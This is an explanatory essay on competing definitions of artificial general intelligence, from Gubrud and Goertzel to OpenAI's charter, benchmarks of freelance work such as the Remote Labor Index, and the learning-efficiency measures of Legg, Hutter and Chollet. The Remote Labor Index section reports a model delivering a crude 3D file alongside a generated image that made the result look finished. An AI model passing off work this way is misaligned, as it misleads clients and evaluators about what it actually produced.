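# How artificial general intelligence should be defined, and why definitions disagree

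## Where the term came from and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad ability, rather than one that does a single thing, such as play chess or translate text. Most people who use the term also have a level of ability in mind, usually close to a human's. Beyond that, they disagree. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. ARC Prize, the organisation whose reasoning test Astra had just come close to completing, praised the model but wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

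Brockman was not dogmatic about it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the same briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". The concept has been fuzzy since people began using the term.

### Two coinages

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by the physicist Mark Gubrud, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories, or a military production system run entirely by AI, would make any standoff between equal powers unstable, because neither side could risk starting its build-up late. He needed a name for machines that could run such a system without people, and defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as AI that would match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in "essentially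 any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person. These machines did not have to work like a brain, be "conscious", or have any other ability irrelevant to the job. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in tasks such as managing a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes Gubrud's definition without the words "industrial or military", so it seems to be about human work in general. The full wording appears in *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

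Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same three words without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001, while Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were then editing a book, provisionally titled "Real AI", about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed a poor description of the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used it for a different idea, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.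 The new name also appealed because it recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The small group that took up the name resented being dismissed. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that anyone who spoke of building thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase". Programs kept winning at single tasks, but each win seemed to matter less once it had happened. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people soon stopped treating chess as a proxy for thought. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), traces the appeal of "AGI" to this pattern, because the term named what the narrow successes had left out.

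Burnell and colleagues quote the definition of AGI in the book *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). An AGI, by this definition, has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve varied and complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems its makers never prepared it for. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel go further and describe a program "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". They hold that a system cannot be intelligent unless it can learn, above all on its own and step by step.

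The two definitions overlap, since Gubrud's machines also acquire knowledge, but they would classify some systems differently. Gubrud would have called a machine AGI if it could staff every mine, factory and command post in a country, even if it had no understanding of itself. Goertzel and Pennachin would have had grounds to disagree. A self-directed program that keeps learning new kinds of problem, at about the level of a bright child, is close to what their 2007 book describes, but it would be no use for the military work in Gubrud's definition.

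Musser writes that the term's meaning has slipped since business leaders took it over. The meaning has changed, but there was no single agreed meaning before then. Even in the 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel let contributors use their own ideas of intelligence and asked only that each be clear about his.

### How broad, how good, compared with whom

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide how many kinds of task the system must handle, how well it must handle them, and whose performance to compare it with. People conflate the first two in ordinary conversation, as if a more general system were simply a smarter one.

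Musser calls the level of intelligence a second dimension, independent of generality, and illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and an early large language model (LLM). The calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person, but it does nothing else. The LLM, a program that learns to predict text and can then respond to whatever a user types, would attempt a poem, a recipe or a legal question, but was often bad at all of them. Goertzel had earlier made the same distinction, formally defining "generality of intelligence" separately from its degree.

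People disagree about how much weight to put on breadth alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that predicting the next word is an unusual task because a model must learn grammar and a good deal about the world to do it well, and can then be asked to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, AGI arrived several years ago and has become more capable since. Most other definitions require both breadth and capability. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, look for systems that are highly general and highly capable.

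Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, rejects the claim on different grounds. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole Internet and use large amounts of computing power on simple questions. His complaint is about the resources a system uses, not the breadth or level of its abilities. Pennachin and Goertzel used the term "efficient intelligence" to take those resources into account. In their imagined IQ test for computers, a program that scores 500 while running on 5,000 machines has more intelligence than one that scores 100 on a single machine, but less efficient intelligence.

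Breadth also comes in degrees. Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others. This is true of people too. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most of us estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. If humans are the model of general intelligence, then a generally intelligent system can have strengths and weaknesses.

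Definitions also differ on which people "human level" refers to. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, and they would report what share of that sample a system outperforms. A system above the median on all of the ten mental faculties they list matches at least half the sample on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone in the sample, a far stronger result, but people could reasonably call either system human-level. According to Fortune (2026), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Each of these is a human baseline, meaning the measured or assumed performance of a specified group of people, and a machine can meet one while falling short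 of another. Goertzel thinks the human reference point is arbitrary. He and the other early researchers expected machines to go past it to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

### Performance, capability and mechanism

Suppose a learner takes her driving test on a dry morning and passes. Her performance is what she did during the test. Her capability is what the examiner infers from this, which is that she can also drive on other roads, at night and in the rain. The mechanism is what went on in her head. She may have been anticipating the traffic, or she may have memorised the test route, and the two can look identical on the day. A good driver can also fail because she misheard an instruction.

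*Representation in large language models* (2025) has a similar case, in which a woman finds her way either with a map or with a simple rule about turning right. The paper concludes that neither success nor failure at a task establishes what lies behind it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI systems to a child who fails a false-belief test only because the wording of the question confused her. The test checks whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. An LLM can fail for equally superficial reasons, such as the format of the prompt or a limit on the length of the answer. Some models cannot reply in the required form at all, yet the probabilities they assign to the possible answers suggest that they have the ability being tested.

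In 2024, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin linked performance to capability by proposing that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition, and *Just aware enough* (2026) explains which errors it guards against. In a driving test, for example, requiring reliability rules out a candidate who passes by luck. Taking conditions into account avoids failing a good driver who misheard an instruction. Requiring that success not be a coincidence rules out a candidate who memorized the route.

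Writers in this literature often contrast performance with "competence", a usage that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965, but they mean different things by it. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, competence is the possession of a capability. In *Representation in large language models*, following the psychologist Chaz Firestone, it is the "internal rules and states" that explain the capability. Two people can therefore agree that a model has shown competence when one means that it can do the task and the other means that it does the task in the right way.

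Most definitions of AGI deliberately leave out how a system works. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that intelligence is "about what, not how", though they allowed that the what might require a particular how. Burnell and colleagues also stay neutral about how a system works. Pei Wang, a contributor to the 2007 book, instead defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a system that never runs short of either cannot have it. AIXI, a mathematical design by Marcus Hutter, assumes infinite computing power and would solve any problem at least as well as any real machine could. Under Wang's definition it is not intelligent at all, which Pennachin and Goertzel found unintuitive. Two people can therefore agree completely on what a system would do and still disagree on whether it is intelligent.

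### What counts as evidence

In AI, the usual counterpart of the driving test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that the tasks should represent real-world use, but plenty of benchmarks are deliberately artificial. ARC-AGI-3, the test at issue in September 2026, is a set of abstract turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize records whether a system finishes and how many actions it takes. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

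A benchmark score measures performance under particular conditions. One of the most important is the harness, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, but they admit that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

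Most people now define AGI as a capability, but a capability can't be observed directly, so it still has to be inferred from behaviour. According to *Just aware enough*, researchers rely mainly on observable behaviour when studying both animals and AI systems. They therefore have to choose which behaviour to accept as evidence, and what it is evidence of. For example, completing a piece of paid work is good evidence that a system is useful but may reveal little about how well it learns, while the reverse is true of quickly mastering an unfamiliar game.

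The main positions differ in that choice. OpenAI's 2018 charter bases its definition on work, describing AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize bases its definition on learning, and would reserve the term for a system that can pick up any skill a person can, with no more effort than a person needs. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. require the full range of human mental abilities and test for them one by one. Another group requires the adaptive competence that people share with other animals. Some researchers would replace the term or stop using it.

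## Defining AGI by what a system gets done

People who define AGI by results want to judge machines by their finished work, as an employer can judge a bookkeeper by looking at the books, without a theory of how he thinks. One advantage is that anyone can inspect finished work, including people who disagree about what intelligence is. Results are also what most outsiders want to know about. A company wants to know whether it can leave its invoices to a program, and a government wants to know whether jobs, tax receipts or the military balance are about to change. They can answer these questions without first settling whether the program understands what it is doing.

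Someone still has to decide which results count, and how many of them a system needs.

### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known early proposal in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. The reasoning, as Jones and Bergen summarise it in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), is that if people can't tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Turing considered the test very general because the interrogator could bring up almost any subject.

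Jones and Bergen then ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator had five minutes with both witnesses at once. One machine, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. Interrogators picked it over the real person in 73% of its games. When the researchers told the same model only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which suggests that interrogators were not simply guessing.

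GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's criterion, but few people thought this settled whether it was intelligent. The interrogators' messages help explain why. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. A machine that answered every question about chess or chemistry would have given itself away, so GPT-4.5 did better by appearing to know less. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests humanlikeness, not intelligence. Turing may have expected the two to go together, since in 1950 intelligence looked like the hardest part of a human to imitate.

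They argue that the persona was more than a trick, because in a three-way game the machine has to seem more human than an actual person every time, and superficial touches alone cannot achieve that. This is only partly convincing, because the reasons interrogators gave most often concerned linguistic style, such as typos. The experiment does establish the narrower point that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short conversation without the other person noticing. That matters a good deal for fraud and some customer service, but most jobs don't require the worker to pass for human.

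### Paid work as the measure

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. They would have to do the work acceptably, but would not have to hide that they were machines or outperform the best person in the trade. Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do, which avoids an arbitrary pass mark. But that fraction depends on whether one counts occupations or workers. Cashier and court interpreter are each one occupation, for example, but far more people work as cashiers.

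OpenAI's charter sets a pass mark by requiring "highly autonomous systems" to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Applying this standard requires deciding what nearly every word in it means, though it sounds more exact than Nilsson's test.

The charter's "most" could mean 51% or nearly everything. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the strict reading, under which one would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. Writing before GPT-6 came out, he thought AI clearly did not meet that standard. Under the literal reading, a system would qualify once it was better than humans at slightly more than half of the work, when millions of people might still have jobs that no machine could do. The charter also doesn't specify whether to measure work by tasks, occupations, hours or wages.

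"Outperform" is no easier to define. A machine translation may be clumsier than a professional's, but it is instant and costs almost nothing, so a tourist reading a menu would prefer it, while a diplomat working on a treaty would not. If price counts, a system can also do a task better than a person and still be too expensive to use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that many tasks already can't justify the cost of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. They also object to selecting test tasks by each industry's share of GDP, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate, and includes chip design and quantitative trading. So "economically valuable" might refer to work in the industries that make up the most GDP today, or to work where more intelligence would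 earn the most.

This doesn't matter much in a mission statement, but it matters more when money depends on the definition, as it did after Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into their contract.

### The Levels of AGI grid

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid defining AGI by a single threshold. Their *Levels of AGI* classifies systems by performance, in ascending levels, and by generality, which is either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out the performance thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. An "Emerging" system performs roughly at the level of an unskilled person, a "Competent" system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system has to reach the threshold for its level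 on most of a wide range of tasks.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go, is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". It plays better than nearly all skilled players but can't do anything else. More training at Go might raise its level but would never move it into the general column. The LLMs of 2024 are in the general column, but only at its lowest level, "Emerging AGI". The grid's main attraction is that people impressed by AlphaGo and people impressed by a chatbot can point to the right square for each system instead of arguing over one word.

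The comparison with *skilled* adults makes the levels harder to reach than they sound. Todd defends it on the grounds that employers hire specialists for most jobs, rather than people at random. A model that writes better contracts than the average adult may still write worse ones than the average lawyer, who is the person an employer would hire to write them.

Morris and colleagues also treat autonomy differently from OpenAI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, notes that they grade it separately, by how people and the system work together. A system that could do most skilled work but always waited for instructions might count as "Competent AGI" on their grid but fail OpenAI's definition because it was not "highly autonomous".

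According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of it instead. The percentiles are a bigger problem. Burnell and colleagues, who regard the grid as a first step, say that existing tests lack robust comparisons with people. Without those comparisons, anyone who calls a model "Expert" is estimating where the 90th percentile lies.

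Today's models are also hard to place because their abilities are jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. In early 2026 Todd judged that AI could recall text better and knew more languages than any human, but was worse than almost everyone at anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. On the grid, a general system needs to reach the threshold on most tasks, so a few exceptional abilities don't raise its level much, and its weaker tasks limit it unless they are few enough to fall outside "most". Some people put the jaggedness in the name. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in business and education, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

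### A test with real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, is the closest thing to a direct test of the work-based definitions. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) obtained finished work from professionals, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the necessary files, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The largest took over 100 hours, and some cost over $10,000.

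An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through a job by itself, gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The percentage of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupted files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, and an 8-second video when the client had wanted 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple web graphics.

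Mazeika and colleagues also added up what each agent would have earned. Manus would have made $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. It completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, because the projects it completed were relatively cheap. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more. So even with a fixed set of jobs and known prices, "most" of the work can mean most of the projects or most of the money.

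Scores then rose quickly. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the earlier rise came from a better set-up. In 2025 the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, and one of the harnesses stopped after an hour by default. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise the first one's work and send it back for revision. The budget was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. That is fair for finding out what AI can do for a paying client, who would also use a good set-up, but the jump from 2.5%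 to 15.8% doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. The higher budget also makes "outperform" ambiguous again, because half of the projects cost $200 or less when a person did them, and $150 is not far below that.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needed physical labour, a team or conversation with the client, as well as work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, let alone of all the work in the economy. They concede that an agent could score 100% and still be worse than people at the excluded work. Leaving out content writing, however, makes AI look worse. They dropped it because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have revealed little.

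The index also gives reason to doubt that anyone can inspect finished work. To save money, the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge. After being tuned on older models, the agent gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators had given it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude, untextured 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, along with an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. A client who saw only the picture might have been satisfied, because catching the problem requires opening the 3D file in the right program and knowing what to look for.

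Other tests of work have had similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported in July that agents completed about one in four real work tasks on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) used tasks from their own workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. An employee who left a third of every task for colleagues to fix would soon lose the job. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff.

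### The claim that AGI is already here

A system that fails at more than half of a set of freelance projects might still be generally intelligent, since plenty of people would fail at more than half of them too. No single freelancer does animation, architecture, sound editing and data analysis to a professional standard, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that they compare each agent with a workforce of specialists. This argument is a good part of the case that AGI has already arrived.

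Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the arrival of language models. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made that case in a 2023 essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the chatbots of the day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and hard to program. Later computers were vastly better but not more general in kind.

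Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) went further in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and claimed that it does. The four are from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They count GPT-4.5's success at Turing's game as evidence. They assume that humans have general intelligence, and argue that a fair standard can't demand perfection because general intelligence comes in degrees and varies between people. They also complain about sceptics who respond to every new success by predicting failure at something slightly harder. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion: "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

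Nature published at least two replies. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and LLMs by their outputs alone, since engineers know how an LLM produces its output. This objection applies to any behaviour used as evidence. The other reply, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is directly about results. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues mistake success on tests for flexible competence in the world. They say companies train their models on material that closely resembles the tests, and the models then do worse when conditions change only modestly. They also note that earlier chatbots fooled judges in Turing-style contests with conversational tricks.

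Their other main argument is that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that people who define it by useful work have weakened the definition. This history fits Legg and Goertzel, whom they cite, but not Gubrud, whose earlier definition was about replacing people.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject economic definitions but then, a little awkwardly, turn to economic evidence. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns. This is weak evidence about ability, because firms take years to reorganise around a new tool and the estimates concern older models. Their remarks on mathematics are also dated. They discounted AI solutions to open problems as the recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems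 that were obscure rather than deep. Anthropic has since announced that Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Their point about reliability has held up better. In the recent Epoch tests, even the newest models fell short of what an ordinary employer expects.

Chen and colleagues' case is therefore strong on breadth but much weaker if the standard is dependable professional work, as it is in OpenAI's definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig never claimed that current systems meet that standard.

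### Problems with work as a yardstick

The work that people do for money keeps changing, partly because of machines. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. If someone had defined AGI then as machines that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, based on the jobs of the time, a fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters would come close to meeting the definition today, and nobody would call it intelligent. If we instead update the list of jobs as work changes, a system could get steadily more capable and never meet the definition. Once machines do a job cheaply, people stop paying much for it, and the work that still pays well tends to be work that machines can't yet do.

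Mazeika and colleagues answer this by contrasting AI with electronic calculators, which replaced the people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people retrained for. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, and had not merely been fitted to those particular tasks, would probably have many of the same general skills as people and could learn the new jobs too. This is plausible, but a score on a fixed set of past projects can't establish that the AI wasn't merely fitted to such tasks. Keeping 230 of the 240 projects secret, as they do, stops a company from training on those briefs, but not from training on thousands of similar ones.

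Definitions based on what a system gets done include or exclude physical work by stipulation. OpenAI's definition has no exemption for it, so on a plain reading it covers nursing, cooking and plumbing. Morris and colleagues don't require physical tasks, though they accept that being able to do them would make a system more general. Gubrud, whose examples include mines and aeroplanes, clearly had physical operations in mind. The same software could therefore count as AGI under one definition but need capable robotic hands to count under another. Leaving physical work out is convenient, because robotics has its own difficulties and an AI that did only office work would still change a great deal, but that wouldn't satisfy an employer who needs a roof repaired.

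The hardest case is a large collection of narrow systems. OpenAI's definition refers to "systems", in the plural, so it could cover ten thousand programs that together outperform people at most paid work, even if each is built for one occupation and useless outside it. Such a collection would matter as much economically as a single general machine, but it is much less clear that it would be AGI, because none of the programs is general.

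The Remote Labor Index happens to include a measure for each possibility. The automation rate belongs to one agent at a time. A second measure, "autoflation", is the fall in the price of the whole set of projects when the client uses the cheapest acceptable option for each one, whether that is a person or *any* of the AI agents. If *H* is the human's price for a project and *A* is the price of the cheapest AI that completes it acceptably, then

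autoflation = 1 − (sum of the smaller of *H* and *A*) ÷ (sum of *H*)

and a project that no AI can complete stays at the human price. Take three projects that cost $100, $200 and $700 when people do them. One agent can do only the first, for $5, and another can do only the second, for $10. The client now pays $715 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 28.5%, although neither agent can do more than one project in three. With enough specialists, autoflation could approach 100% while every automation rate stayed close to zero.

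It isn't always obvious what counts as one system. In the 2025 tests, Mazeika and colleagues gave some of the agents separate models for generating images, speech and video, and told them to use these whenever a project called for it, so each of these agents was a combination of several models. People also use calculators and hire subcontractors, so relying on other models hardly disqualifies an agent, but a program that decides which tool a job needs is different from a collection of tools.

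Nilsson argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most paid work, but he didn't want researchers to get there by building a special-purpose system for each job. He wanted general systems that people could teach, as they teach a new employee, to do any of thousands of jobs. A record of finished work isn't enough to tell the two approaches apart, because both may complete every job on the list. The difference appears when a new job comes up, because a general system can start to learn it, while the special-purpose approach requires engineers to build another system.

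## Defining AGI by how efficiently a system learns

People who define AGI by learning care most about how a system handles a new job. They distrust skill as a measure of intelligence because a developer can supply it, either by writing the solution to a task into the program or by giving the program so much practice that every situation resembles one it was trained on. François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

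Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table for a video game. The table pairs a vast number of recorded situations with good responses, and the program copies the response from the situation most like the current one. With enough recordings it would play superbly, but it would be useless at any other game. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, had some of the same weakness. It beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but only in a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

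If two students get the same mark in Italian, but one started a month ago and the other grew up in Rome, the mark alone doesn't show which of them is better at learning languages. Researchers who define intelligence by learning efficiency consider a system more intelligent the less data or practice it needs to become good at something new. They disagree about which new things to include and which resources to count when measuring efficiency.

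### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier found a way to stop developers from buying a score, at least on paper, which was to test the system on everything. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and made the range as wide as they could:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in the set *E*

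The agent, *π* (pi), could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, *μ* (mu), is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

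The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they chose these to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

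Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that collects the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that collects half the reward in each scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. The specialist wins only because it does well in the simplest environment, which has the most weight. Deep Blue could only play chess, which takes a much longer program to describe, so its excellent play adds almost nothing to its score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can learn at least a little in almost every environment.

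The measure also depends on how fast the agent learns. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent must alternate between two actions to earn a reward that halves every round. An agent that repeats the same action for ten rounds before it starts alternating loses more than 99% of the reward it could have earned.

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the formula defines intelligence but isn't a usable test. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it isn't straightforward.

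### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, this is the language of a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose we choose a different reference machine, on which the first of the three environments takes 3 bits to describe and the last takes 1. The specialist's score falls to 0.125 while the all-rounder's stays at 0.4375, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

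Legg and Hutter knew that this could happen, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how large the effect could be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They start with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design, which gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same reference machine. They take AIXI's first action and describe an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever ("hell") and any other first action leads to full reward for ever ("heaven"). They then weight environments so that this one gets nearly all the weight. As a result, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

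A similar choice of weights can make any policy that a computer could follow score close to the maximum, even "do nothing". Leike and Hutter give most of the weight to an environment that permanently cuts off the agent's reward the moment it departs from that policy. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter themselves call these reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but we would then have to choose the standard. A ranking can also reverse without such a contrived machine, since a difference of only two bits reversed it in the toy example.

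*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another problem. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, so a measure meant to cover all environments mostly reflects performance in very simple ones.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet argues that intelligence makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, not on a universal scale, and that the sensible range for AI is the tasks that matter to people. Human intelligence is specialised too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. They can hardly reason in four dimensions.

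Within a range of tasks, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are the relevant information that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much it still has to work out for itself, because the situations it will face differ from those it practised on. He measures all three using program lengths, as fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Without the technicalities, each task contributes

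value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, and both have a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so the last part of the formula comes to 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second learns more slowly and needs experience of 1.1, so it gets 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. They play equally well, but the first counts as three times as intelligent on this task. A program with a complete strategy built in would have almost nothing left to work out, so it would score close to zero however well it played.

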